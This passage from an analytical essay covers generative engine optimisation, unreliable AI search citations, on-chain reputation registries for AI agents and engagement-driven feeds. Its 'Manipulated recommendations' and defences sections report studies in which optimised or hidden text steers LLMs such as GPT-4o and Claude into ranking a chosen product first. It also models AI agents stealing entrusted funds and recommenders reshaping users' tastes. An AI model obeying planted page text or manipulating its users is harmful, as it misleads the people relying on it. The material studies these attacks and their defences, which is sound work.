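GEO would mostly reward good evidence if engines cited the pages that best supported their answers, but a 2023 audit found that their citations often failed to support what they said. Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang audited Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. Martinez reports that citations fully supported only 51.5 percent of the engines' sentences, and that 74.5 percent of citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

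A 2026 study of Google's AI Overviews, also described by Martinez, classified about 11 percent of 98,020 separate claims as insufficiently supported. This looks better than the earlier audit's result, but some of the apparent improvement may come from counting individual claims instead of whole sentences. If a sentence makes three claims and each has an independent 89 percent chance of being supported, the chance that all three are supported is only about 70 percent.

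A cited page can support a sentence and still be unreliable. In another 2026 audit, between 71.4 and 86.3 percent of the sources that AI assistants cited were credible, depending on the assistant and the topic. Martinez also describes an experiment in which models answered questions from conflicting pages. The models strongly favoured pages that addressed the question directly, often over pages with signs of credibility such as scientific references or a neutral tone. Like relevance scores, this preference can reward a page that is on topic but gives the wrong answer.

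Not being cited is weak evidence against a page. In Tian and colleagues' experiments, 43 percent of pages on the right topic got no citation. They compared 949 uncited pages with cited pages for the same queries. In 65.5 percent of cases the uncited page lacked the information needed, as when it covered British tax deadlines and the question was about American ones, which is a good reason not to cite it. But in 23.6 percent the engine couldn't read the page properly, for example because the text appeared only after a script had run. In another 5.5 percent the cause was outside the page, such as a preference for Wikipedia when it had the same facts. A language model made these diagnoses, and human annotators agreed with 84 percent of those they checked.

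### How much citations vary

The same question can produce different citations an hour later. Researchers often measure this with the *Jaccard similarity* of two lists, which is the number of items they share divided by the number of distinct items across both. Martinez describes a study that followed four engines for 45 days and found a similarity of about 0.34 to 0.42 between the sources cited on different days. At that level, two answers with six sources each would share three or four. Repeats within 24 hours differed by about as much, so most of the variation can't be due to changes on the web.

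Citations also change over longer periods. Pages cited in Google's AI Overviews two months apart had an 18 percent overlap, compared with 45 percent for Google's ordinary search results.

The variation begins before the model chooses what to cite. In Jiang and colleagues' data from ChatGPT 5.5 Instant, the candidate pages retrieved in two runs of the same question had an average similarity of 0.29. Almost 45 percent of the candidates appeared in only one of the 20 runs, and fewer than 8 percent in 14 or more. Similarity was somewhat higher for whole sites, at 0.40, because ChatGPT often retrieved a different page from the same site. Pages that came up more often in the other runs were also more likely to be cited, so chance isn't the whole explanation.

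This makes it easy for publishers to believe that useless edits work. Suppose an engine cites a page in 30 percent of answers. The owner tries ten edits that have no effect and tests each edit on eight answers. On average, the most successful edit will appear to raise the citation rate to about 56 percent. She will probably keep it and may recommend it to others. This is another case of regressional Goodhart, in which the error is sampling luck.

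Monitoring tools add further error. A firm tracking how often ChatGPT cites it may query OpenAI's models through the API, which is easier to automate than the website. Jiang and colleagues found that the candidate pages from the API and five pages of Google results together included only 26.2 percent of the pages that ChatGPT 5.5 Instant cited on the website, and 48.7 percent of the sites. A firm that optimises for such a tool is therefore relying on an imperfect measure of citations, which are themselves only a proxy for relevance, trust and quality.

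### Manipulated recommendations

Adding text to a page can have much larger effects when the text is written only to influence the model. In *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok 3 lists of ten products from Amazon's search and asked for recommendations. The product listed last never reached the top five. When the researchers added optimised text to its description, using the most effective strategy for each model, it came first in an average of 80.3 percent of trials and reached the top five in 91.4 percent.

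These models are no longer the newest. The researchers also supplied the lists themselves, whereas a real seller would first have to get into the top ten. The experiment shows how easily sellers can manipulate the last step, but not how often anyone succeeds in a live shop. It also shows how much the models relied on the original order when nobody interfered.

Tests on deployed engines have found smaller effects. Martinez reports that Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr got an engine to recommend an invented camera 59.4 percent of the time, up from 34.0 percent. Another team moved its target up about three places in a Perplexity model's rankings. The companies have changed their products since then, so these figures may not reflect current success rates.

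Puerto and colleagues note that when several sellers manipulate the same engine, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by manipulating, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if nobody did. Honest GEO has a milder version of this problem. If all sellers improve their descriptions, their relative positions may not change, but shoppers get better descriptions.

### Four tests for honest optimisation

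The same engine reads a helpful summary and a hidden command as text, so the method of delivery doesn't distinguish optimisation from manipulation. Nor does the wish to be cited, which honest publishers share. Martinez proposes four tests, all of which an edit has to pass:

1. **Meaning.** The facts and qualifications on the page are still true.
2. **Evidence.** Readers can verify its statistics, reviews and references.
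3. **No commands.** The page informs people and contains no hidden instructions to the model.
4. **Disclosure and fairness.** The page makes any commercial interest clear and doesn't invent faults in competitors.

The unsourced robot statistic fails the second test unless the publisher can show where it came from. An invented customer review also fails, however natural it sounds.

A harder case is a small firm that sells a stain remover for wool. It asks a chatbot to move the instructions to the top of its page, add the result of a genuine laboratory test that the firm commissioned and published, and make the wording more confident. If the chatbot changes "removes most fresh wine stains" to "removes wine stains", the edit fails the first test. If it keeps the qualification, the page passes the first three tests, and also the fourth, because the page is obviously the firm's own. But an answer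 engine may repeat the claim without mentioning that the seller made it, so the person who needs that disclosure may never see it.

Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, would probably treat this page as an attack if the firm aimed to manipulate the answer. They define an attack by its malicious purpose, which a reranker can't observe. The attack pages in their study add statistics, citations and authoritative phrasing to suit the model's preferences, but stay factually consistent with the originals and contain no instructions.

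I think the four tests are the better standard for judging the firm, since punishing it for a truthful and well-organised page seems unfair. But the tests measure honesty, not usefulness, so the stain remover's page can pass all four and still take a citation from an independent page with better advice.

### Defences and small publishers

Engines can resist manipulation in several ways, some of which do little harm to honest publishers. For example, an engine can treat everything it retrieves as information and never as instructions. This doesn't hurt a small shop whose page had no instructions on it, but it also does nothing about invented reviews or text that is merely persuasive.

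Filters that look for unnatural writing catch some attacks but are less useful against fluent text, which Jin and colleagues deliberately produced. A method called GRADA instead compares the retrieved pages with one another before reranking them. Martinez reports that it reduced the success of some attacks by up to about 80 percent with little loss of accuracy. But relying on agreement between pages could penalise a specialist who is the only person to have published a particular fact.

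Li and colleagues built a defence against the fluent, factually faithful rewrites that other filters miss. They trained a reranker to place the optimised version of a page below both the original and another relevant page. They also gave the answer-writing model a list of lessons from earlier successes and failures. Across seven GEO methods and five models, the share of successful attacks fell from 50.32 to 6.20 percent, while the engine's use of harmless pages stayed at 94.12 percent of its earlier level.

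The remaining 5.88 percent loss of honest pages can outweigh the benefit if attacks are rare. Suppose an engine would use 950 honest pages, and 50 manipulated ones are competing for a place. The defence reduces the number of successful attacks from about 25 to 3, but it also excludes about 56 honest pages. This assumes the loss would be the same in ordinary searches, where most candidate lists may contain no attack. Other honest pages may fill the empty places, in which case readers would lose less than the excluded publishers.

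Small publishers may suffer most from such mistakes. A shop owner who can't afford a copywriter may ask a chatbot to write her page, and the result may resemble the optimised pages the reranker learned to demote. Martinez warns that a strict filter against promotion could penalise small firms for describing their own products, while a lax one favours whoever can produce the most content. General GEO advice may not help small publishers either, since Tian and colleagues found that standard rewriting rules reduced citations for some specialised topics. They found that fixing a page's particular problem worked better and changed only about 5 percent of its content.

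Martinez therefore recommends that engines check how their defences affect different kinds of publisher. An average can hide large differences between them. If small publishers receive a tenth of an engine's honest citations, an overall loss of 5.9 percent could mean that large publishers lose 3 percent of theirs and small ones lose 32 percent.

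## Trust ratings and reputation scores

Trust is an expectation about how someone will behave, and trustworthiness is how they actually behave. A *trust rating* summarises feedback from past dealings. A dog owner might trust a sitter because of a 4.9-star rating, but whether the dog gets walked depends on the sitter's trustworthiness.

A rating is informative about conduct only if four conditions roughly hold:

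1. **Comparable scales.** Raters mean similar things by the same score.
2. **Real dealings.** Raters have actually done business with the party they rate.
3. **Independent raters.** Ten ratings come from ten people, who are free to say what they think.
4. **Costly identities.** A party with a bad record can't cheaply drop it and start again under a new name.

### How ratings fail in online marketplaces

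Rating scales stop being comparable when ratings inflate. A guest who found a rented flat adequate may give it five stars out of kindness, knowing that three would lose the host bookings. Once most guests do this, four stars looks like a complaint, and the next guest has even more reason to give five. This inflation is drift, because the guests aren't trying to mislead anyone.

Zervas, Proserpio and Byers (2015), in *A First Look at Online Reputation on Airbnb*, collected ratings for more than 600,000 Airbnb properties. Nearly 95 percent averaged 4.5 or 5 stars, while hotels on TripAdvisor averaged 3.8. Part of that gap may reflect real differences between flats and hotels. But several thousand properties were listed on both sites, and more of them had top ratings on Airbnb than on TripAdvisor. The two sites' ratings of the same property were also only weakly correlated, so it is unlikely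 that both measured quality well.

Raters are less candid when they fear retaliation. Buyers and sellers on eBay could once leave each other negative ratings, so a buyer who complained risked getting one in return. Some unhappy buyers therefore said nothing, and sellers' records looked better than their conduct warranted. In 2008, eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings for buyers.

Purchased reviews come from people who never dealt with the seller, or who did so only because the seller paid them. *Fake It Till You Make It* (Luca and Zervas, 2016) studied restaurant reviews that Yelp's software had filtered out as suspicious, roughly 16 percent of the total. That share is only a rough guide to the amount of fraud, because a filter can remove honest reviews and miss well-written fakes. Restaurants with few reviews or recent bad ones were more likely to have suspicious favourable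 reviews.

*Sybil identities* are multiple accounts that one party controls but presents as independent. A seller can use them to write her own reviews. She can also abandon an account with a bad record and open a new one, which economists call whitewashing. Both are easier when anyone can open an account for free, and marketplaces can make them harder by checking bank details or business papers.

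### Fifteen false ratings

Suppose a seller has five honest ratings that average 60 out of 100, and buyers trust sellers who average at least 90. The number of false ratings of 100 she needs is

honest ratings × (target − current average) / (100 − target)

which is 5 × 30/10, or 15. The 20 ratings then add up to 300 + 1,500 = 1,800 and average 90. With 50 honest ratings she would need 150, so a long record makes manipulation more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

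If the site sets no maximum score, adding one false rating of 240 to five honest ratings that total 300 raises the average to (300 + 240)/6 = 90. Using the median instead of the average removes the advantage of such extreme values. But false ratings can determine the median once they outnumber honest ones, and in this example six false ratings of 100 would raise it to 100. A seller with few honest ratings may therefore find the median easier to manipulate than the average.

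### A public registry of AI agents

AI agents increasingly buy services from strangers' agents. ERC-8004, a standard for public registries on blockchains (ledgers that many computers maintain jointly), is meant to give them a shared record of whom to trust. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected the standard's records on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base blockchains from its launch in early 2026 to 13 May.

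The standard has three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing its services. The reputation registry stores feedback. Each entry contains the rater's address, the agent's number, a score and up to two free-form labels such as "uptime", and can link to a file with further evidence. The validation registry is meant for independent checks of agents' work, but nobody had launched it on these blockchains by the end of the study.

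Anyone can rate an agent except its owner and authorised operators. The registry returns the average rating for whichever raters and labels the user selects, and has no official score. The specification warns that an average over all raters is open to Sybil manipulation. The registry's designers expected other companies to build services that pick out credible raters, but Xiong and colleagues found that these services didn't yet exist.

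| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and at least one listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Raters | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Raters flagged as Sybil | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged raters | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after their removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
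| Median cost of one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The scores aren't comparable, partly because the design lets developers use the same field for star ratings, yes-or-no answers, response times or revenue in dollars. On Base, 764 scores were above 100, and almost all of those were revenue figures. Even among the 19 Ethereum scores labelled "review", some raters used a five-point scale and others a hundred-point one, so the median was 4 and the average was 36.5. Of the 159 agents rated on both BSC and Base, nearly all scored between 90 and 100 on BSC, while their scores on Base ranged from 40 to 100. The two sets of scores were uncorrelated.

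There is also little evidence that raters had used the agents. On Ethereum and Base, about 99 percent of ratings included neither a payment record nor a link to a task, and on BSC no rating included either. Xiong and colleagues then looked for payments that the ratings did not mention. Only 6.2 percent of raters on Base had ever sent a payment of the type used by x402, a payment system for AI agents. Some of the others may have tried a free service or paid in another way. But 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents on Base had no link to a description, and it is hard to see how customers would have found them through the registry.

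Changing a score is very cheap. Raters pay only the blockchain's transaction fee, so the 15 false ratings in the example above would cost about 4 cents on Base and 83 cents on Ethereum. Most agents would need fewer than 15. Xiong and colleagues calculated how many ratings of 100 would raise each agent's average to 90, using only labels that seemed to have a hundred-point scale. On each blockchain, the median agent needed one, and 68 to 88 percent of agents needed no more than five.

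Lowering a rival's score can be just as cheap, because the registry accepts negative numbers with up to 38 zeros. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. A user who ignores impossible scores would avoid this attack, but not the one that uses ordinary ratings of 100.

On Base, agents that had received at least one traceable payment had a median total of about $0.70 in such payments, a small sum but 259 times the cost of a rating. This ratio is only a rough guide to the incentive to cheat. It leaves out payments that the researchers couldn't trace to one agent, but it also counts all of an agent's traced income, and a better score might add only part of that.

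### How the study identified Sybil raters

Xiong and colleagues couldn't see who was behind each account, so they grouped raters by where their funding came from. A new blockchain account usually needs some currency to pay fees, and the ledger shows which account first sent it. The researchers traced each rater's first funder, then that funder's first funder, and so on. They treated raters whose funding led back to the same account as a Sybil group, even if the raters were on different blockchains.

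Shared funding is weak evidence when the funder serves many people. A cryptocurrency exchange often sends funds to thousands of customers from the same account. The researchers left out funders that were smart contracts, which are programs running on the blockchain, but don't describe excluding exchanges. A company might also pay its customers' first fees, or openly run several accounts that check whether agents are online. Its ratings could be honest even though they wouldn't be independent.

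On Ethereum, the 73.5 percent of raters who were flagged wrote 41.4 percent of the ratings, or about 2.8 each, while the others wrote about 11 each. Throwaway accounts would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary exchange customers who each rated two or three agents.

The test can also miss Sybil accounts if their operator funds each one from a different source or uses a smart contract to fund them. On Base, the researchers traced 80 accounts that one operator had funded through a contract. Each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of them did nothing afterwards.

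For the largest groups, the raters' behaviour is stronger evidence of common control than their shared funding. One account on BSC had funded 20 raters who wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, almost three quarters of all the ratings on that blockchain. They gave a score of 70 in 73 percent of their ratings and wrote 6,295 ratings in their busiest 24 hours. Exchange customers acting separately would be unlikely to behave this way. The evidence that a few operators produced most of the ratings on BSC is therefore strong, but the exact share of raters who were Sybils is much less certain, especially on Ethereum.

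It is also unclear what the operators wanted. Among agents rated by both flagged and unflagged raters, the flagged ratings raised scores by an average of 10.9 points on Ethereum, as one would expect from self-promotion, but lowered them by 11.5 points on BSC and 5.2 on Base. Attacks on rivals could explain the lower scores, but so could a mix of rating scales. For example, Base had 2,946 ratings labelled "trade", all of them 0.

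### When a reputation is worth keeping

Honest raters wouldn't be enough if agents could escape their ratings. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent that can either keep working honestly or steal what its customers have entrusted to it and start again with a damaged or new reputation. It abandons its reputation if

(θ − s)v − r + βV(new) > fv − h + βV(old)

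Here v is the value of the business that customers currently entrust to the agent. If it steals a share θ of v, it loses a deposit equal to a share s of v and pays r to start again. If it stays honest, it earns a fee f on each dollar and spends h on the work and on keeping money tied up in the deposit. V(new) and V(old) are the values of its future income with a new and an old reputation, and β is the weight it gives to the next period.

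Suppose an agent handles $1,000 per period, earns $50 in fees and spends $10 on the work. With a discount factor β of 0.95, a steady profit of $40 is worth 40/0.05 = $800. If the agent could steal $500 and start again under a new identity, with no deposit or direct cost, its choice would depend on how long the new identity needs to win back the same business.

| Periods until the new identity earns $40 again | Value of stealing and starting again | Value of staying honest |
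|---|---|---|
| 10 | $979 | $800 |
| 19 | $802 | $800 |
| 30 | $672 | $800 |

An agent may be able to take a new name for free, but the time it spends without income while building a new record can still deter it from cheating. False ratings weaken this deterrent by shortening the wait, because an agent that can buy a convincing record for a few cents has little reason to protect the one it earned.

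A better reputation gives an agent more to lose by being dishonest, but it also brings in more business and therefore more to steal. Gatta and colleagues prove that the temptation to steal can grow with reputation if the amount the agent can steal rises faster than the future income it would give up. In the example, if the agent's reputation attracts a single job worth $10,000, it could steal $5,000, far more than its ordinary future profits are worth.

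They also compare an agent that has to start again after cheating with one that keeps its old identity. Other things being equal, having to start again deters a well-established agent more, because an identity it could keep would retain part of its value. A long record is good evidence of past conduct, but it can hide a recent change. An agent with 1,000 ratings that average 95 still averages 94.9 after one victim gives it a zero.

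The model is theoretical and uses no data on how agents behave. It also assumes that the agent, or whoever controls it, weighs future income sensibly. A badly built agent might cheat or fail its customers even when honesty would pay better.

### Proof of payment

Xiong and colleagues recommend that every rating refer to a payment or task that the registry can verify. ERC-8004 lets raters include a payment reference but doesn't check it. On Base, 770 ratings had one, and 92.6 percent of these came from flagged raters, the same share as for ratings without evidence. The researchers conclude that a claimed payment doesn't help show whether a rating is genuine, because raters can enter anything they like.

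This explanation doesn't fully fit their own data. They traced 669 of the references on Base to payments, and 668 of these had gone to the same escrow contract, which holds a customer's money until a job is finished. So most of the references weren't made up. The operators may have paid their own agents or copied references to other people's payments, or the funding test may have flagged real customers.

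Checking references would stop people from copying them, but a seller could still pay herself from a second account and lose only the fees. If she made a $1 payment for each of 15 false ratings and the platform kept 5 percent, she would lose 75 cents.

Weighting ratings by the amount paid would make this more expensive. If the five honest customers paid $500 in total, she would have to send herself $1,500 to raise her average from 60 to 90, and would lose $75 in fees. Her cost would grow with her honest sales. But one large customer could outweigh many small ones.

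The study also recommends grouping raters by funding source and limiting each group's influence. This would have reduced the effect of the 20 raters on BSC. But if the study's test were used to form the groups, all the customers of a large exchange might have to share one vote, while a careful operator could still get around the limit by funding raters through several exchanges.

### Deposits

A deposit that the agent loses if it cheats works even when nobody reads the ratings. In the example with a ten-period wait, stealing is worth $179 more than honesty, so any deposit above $179 would keep the agent honest, ignoring the cost of tying up the money. If the agent didn't care about the future at all, the deposit would have to exceed $460, which is the $500 it could steal minus the $40 it would earn honestly. Reputation therefore reduces the deposit a marketplace has to demand, even when reputation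 alone isn't enough to keep the agent honest.

Gatta and colleagues point out that deposits also make honest work less profitable. An agent that ties up $300 at a cost of 1 percent per period loses $3 of its $40 profit. An honest new agent with little money may be unable to enter the market.

Someone also has to decide when an agent has cheated. This is fairly easy if the agent disappears with the money, but much harder if a customer says a translation was poor. If the marketplace uses ratings to decide, a rival can buy false complaints to make an honest agent lose its deposit. An independent evaluator avoids that problem, but customers then need a reason to trust the evaluator.

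### Combining usage and competence

AgentRank-UC, which Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025), in *Internet 3.0*, propose, replaces ratings with reports on completed work. Each agent that hires others regularly reports how many calls it made to them, how many succeeded, and their quality, speed, cost and risk. Two calculations similar to PageRank turn the reports into a usage score x, based on how often other agents call an agent, and a competence score y, based on how well it does the work. The final score is proportional to

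xᵖ × y¹⁻ᵖ

where p, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on usage. With p at 0.5, an agent with scores of 0.03 and 0.01 gets 0.017 before rescaling, while one with 0.02 on both gets 0.020. An agent that is popular but mediocre therefore loses to a more balanced one.

Krishanamachari and Rajesh prove that a group of Sybil agents can't take over the whole ranking just by calling one another, but the guarantee is weak. For a group of 8 among 100 agents, with 8 percent of the competence score, a p of 0.5 and PageRank's usual damping factor of 0.85, the upper bound on the group's share of the total score is about 88 percent. The actual share would probably be much lower, but the proof doesn't establish that.

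The proof also assumes that collusion leaves the competence scores unchanged. But these scores come from reports by the agents that made the calls, and a Sybil agent can report that its partner did every job perfectly. The proposal includes signed reports, random audits of 1 to 5 percent of relationships, and less influence for unverified accounts. Signatures show which account sent a report, but not whether the report is true. If one person runs both agents, an audit that compares their records would find that the records match.

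The only test so far is a simulation with 100 agents and three types of task, in which 5 to 10 mediocre agents often called one another. The table shows the mediocre agents' share of the total score under different methods, and the average competence of the ten highest-ranked agents among the rest.

| Method | Sybil group's share | Competence of the top ten others |
|---|---|---|
| Usage alone | 0.14–0.17 | 0.77–0.83 |
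| AgentRank-UC | 0.11–0.12 | 0.81–0.85 |
| Competence alone | 0.08–0.09 | 0.82–0.86 |

AgentRank-UC did better than ranking by usage alone, but ranking by competence alone benefited the Sybil group less on all three tasks and chose better agents on two of them. Krishanamachari and Rajesh argue that giving usage some weight helps when reports are sparse or noisy, which may be true in a real market. In this test, though, adding usage mostly made the ranking easier for the Sybil group to exploit.

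The simulated colluders also never lied about whether a job succeeded, because the program determined each result from the agent's true competence and reported it. An agent that succeeds half the time would therefore have about 50 reported successes in 100 calls, whereas a real colluder could report 100. Until someone tests the method against false reports, its resistance to Sybil agents depends on the assumption that they exaggerate how often they work together but report the results honestly.

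## Engagement as a measure of what people value

Recommenders use engagement, such as clicks, watch time and replies, as evidence of what people value. Most engagement comes from people who aren't trying to judge anything, unlike seller ratings, which buyers intend as judgements. "What people value" can also mean several different things.

Suppose a man lies in bed reading an online quarrel about cycle lanes until one in the morning. The platform records only his behaviour, in this case reading forty replies and writing two. If it asked him whether he wanted more posts like these, he might say no, and that answer would be his *stated preference*. After a week of reflecting on how he spends his evenings, he might instead endorse getting news about the cycle lanes without the insults. Whatever he thinks, sleep may be better for him.

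### The argument from choice

Economists who infer what people want from what they choose are relying on *revealed preference*. Applied to a feed, the argument goes like this:

1. People can scroll past a post or close the app, so they choose what they look at.
2. They choose whatever they prefer to the alternatives.
3. What they prefer at that moment is also what they would want on reflection, and it is good for them.
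4. So a feed that holds people for longer gives them more value.

What people engage with is some evidence of what they value. Someone may say she wants documentaries but watch comedies every night, and a platform that ignored her viewing would have to decide for her what she ought to enjoy. It is also roughly true that people choose what they look at, although only from what the platform shows them.

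The weakest premise behind using engagement to measure value is that what people want in the moment matches what they want on reflection. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a feed to a bowl of crisps at a party. A guest who has eaten nearly all the crisps may love them, or he may be hoping that the host will move the bowl so that he can stop. A host who judges only by how much was eaten will refill the bowl in both cases. Refilling it would probably be right if it held salad, because guests are less likely to eat more salad than they want to on reflection.

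### More time, less value

Kleinberg and colleagues model a platform that aims only to make its users better off but can observe only their behaviour, so any harm in the model comes from misreading users rather than from greed.

Each user has a reflective self and an impulsive self. After each post, the reflective self wants another with probability q. A post it wants is worth v, and the time spent reading it would be worth W elsewhere. Once the reflective self has had enough, further posts are worth nothing to it. But the user keeps reading as long as each post grips the impulsive self, which happens with probability p. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the *moreishness* of the content. The averages per session are:

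posts read = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, the reflective self never opens the app. The table shows a feed with v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8.

| Moreishness (p) | Posts read | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.91 | 0 | 0 |

If a platform raised p step by step, sessions would grow from 5 posts to 14, and then the user would quit. Engagement peaks at 15 posts, just before she quits, when the visit is worth nothing to her.

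The platform can't tell from session length alone whether a change was good. Starting from the first row, raising q to 0.9 doubles the session to 10 posts and the value to 20. Raising p to about 0.83 also doubles the session, but halves the value to 5.

Sessions can lengthen even without impulsiveness, when users need more posts to get what they came for. With p at 0, q at 0.9 and v at only 1.5, the user reads 10 posts and gets a value of 5. A long series of instructional videos that could have been one short video lengthens sessions this way, much as bad results made Bing's users search more.

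Moreishness can be good for the user, because gripping posts are often better posts too. Suppose v rises from 3 to 4 as p goes from 0 to 1. The user is then best off with p at about 0.55, where she reads about six posts and gets a value of 11.5. The engagement-maximising feed would keep her reading for about 20 posts and again leave her with a value of zero.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement is nearly optimal for users if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. A platform can check for moreishness by asking people how long they wanted to stay. In this model, moreishness is p, the probability that a post keeps someone reading after they want to stop. If people wanted 5 posts and read 9, the 4 extra posts imply that p is 0.8.

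This argument treats the reflective self's view as the person's real interest, and someone could reasonably object that the impulsive self's pleasure counts too. If the extra posts were worth as much to the user as what she would have done instead, the longer sessions would not harm her.

### How YouTube and Facebook changed their targets

YouTube's recommender used to favour videos that attracted clicks. A view counted even if the viewer left after five seconds, so misleading titles and thumbnails helped videos get recommended. In 2012 the company switched to watch time, which made them less effective. Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering at YouTube, later wrote that views immediately fell by 20 percent.

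The new target may have favoured conspiracy theories, as the former YouTube engineer Guillaume Chaslot claimed. Thomas and Uminsky also describe data that Chaslot collected on 84,695 videos during one week in April 2019. Videos from an unusually large number of channels led to recommendations for the Russian state broadcaster RT. Chaslot suspected that Russians had learned to manipulate the recommender, but the data can't establish that. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) notes that later studies found viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, so some of the demand for such videos probably didn't come from the recommender.

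YouTube then added satisfaction surveys, in which viewers rate a video from one to five stars. Time spent on a video counts as "valued" only if the viewer gives it four or five. This is an improvement because hours that people regret no longer count in full. But most viewers never fill in a survey, so YouTube trains a model to predict their answers, which means the recommender still relies on a proxy, though one closer to what viewers value.

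Facebook changed its target in January 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg announced that the news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between people, even though he expected time spent on the site to fall. According to internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed in 2021, the company gave a like 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a substantial comment up to 30 when scoring these interactions.

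Suppose a photo of a new baby gets 200 likes and two long comments, for 260 points. A post insulting cyclists gets 20 likes, 20 angry reactions and 15 long comments, for 570 points. The second post scores higher because the formula counts a quarrel as a meaningful interaction.

In the leaked documents, Facebook's researchers wrote that misinformation and toxic content were unusually common among reshared posts. European political parties had also told the company that they had moved towards more negative posts because those did better. Facebook later cut the weight its ranking gave to angry reactions, eventually to zero. Its data scientists found that people then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and were no less active on the site. The company denied that its 2018 ranking change had caused political division, and leaked documents are a selective record. But the effect of removing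 the weight on angry reactions is fairly good evidence that it had been doing harm.

### The audit of Twitter's feed

Milli and colleagues compared what Twitter's ranking showed people with what those people said they wanted. They recruited 806 American users in February 2023 and collected 1,730 responses, as some users took part more than once. Twitter's ranking at the time relied on predictions of engagement, such as whether a user would retweet, reply to or linger on a tweet.

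1. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each user's engagement-based feed and hid them from the user during collection.
2. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. On average, about two tweets appeared in both sets.
3. Each user saw all the tweets in a random order that mixed the two feeds.
4. For every tweet, users reported the author's emotions, their own emotions and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also reported whether the author was hostile to the other side and how the tweet made them feel about each side.

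The experiment randomised the order of the tweets but didn't assign people to different feeds. It shows how the engagement-based and chronological selections differed for the same person at the same moment, but not what months of using either feed would do. The differences in the table are measured in standard deviations.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
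| Anger the author expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt, all tweets | +0.12 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

An earlier version of *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports that 62 percent of the political tweets in the engagement-based feed expressed anger, compared with 52 percent in the chronological feed. The shares expressing hostility to the other side were 46 percent and 38 percent, respectively.

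Engagement was a slightly useful guide to what people said they wanted for tweets in general, but not for political tweets. Users wanted the political tweets in the engagement-based feed slightly less than those in the chronological one, with averages of 0.47 and 0.52 on a scale from −1 for "no" to 1 for "yes", so most users were not rejecting the political tweets they saw in either feed. Twitter's own tests had found that the engagement-based feed made people spend more time on the site, as one would expect if behaviour and stated preferences diverge.

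The participants were younger than Twitter users in general, and about 77 percent of them leaned left. The feed may also have reflected more than engagement. It amplified Elon Musk's tweets far more than anyone else's, and the news site Platformer alleged at the time that Twitter had boosted them deliberately, which Musk denied.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the user had said she wanted most. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement-based feed, almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the user's opponents stayed about the same. A feed based on what people say they want may therefore show them fewer opposing views.

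A small change avoided much of this drawback. Users could answer only "yes", "indifferent" or "no", so many tweets had the same score. The researchers tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility, which greatly reduced hostile content without showing users more from their own side. Both versions chose from only about twenty tweets, half of them picked for engagement, whereas a platform would have many more civil posts from the other side.

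A later study of X (formerly Twitter) looked at users' values instead of their reactions to particular posts. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) reports that researchers surveyed 715 users about 19 basic values and compared their answers with the values expressed in posts. X's ranking was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values. The likely reason, given in 404 Media's *X’s Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, is that when a user replies angrily to an opponent's post, X counts the reply as engagement and shows the user more posts like it.

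This is closer to measuring what people endorse on reflection, but a conflict of values doesn't prove that a post is unwelcome, since a campaigner may want to read her opponents. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tested a more direct approach, in which users set the weight of each value themselves. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, the resulting feeds matched users' values and differed substantially from engagement-based ones. Ziv Epstein, the first author of the X study, warns that feeds of this kind could echo people's existing tastes.

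### When a recommender changes its users' tastes

We have so far assumed that the user's tastes stay fixed while the platform tries to measure them. A recommender that maximises engagement over a long period can also increase engagement by changing those tastes.

Suppose a woman will watch gardening videos for 10 minutes a day or political rants for 8. Each day of rants makes her like them more, which adds a minute to the next day's viewing until she reaches 20 minutes a day. A recommender that maximises today's watch time will always show her gardening and get 300 minutes over 30 days. One that maximises the 30-day total will show her rants and get 522.

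The recommender can do this without any concept of taste, by trying different sequences of videos and keeping those that lead to more viewing later. A company that tests rankings for months and keeps those with the best retention could drift to the same result without anyone intending it, and without an algorithm that plans ahead.

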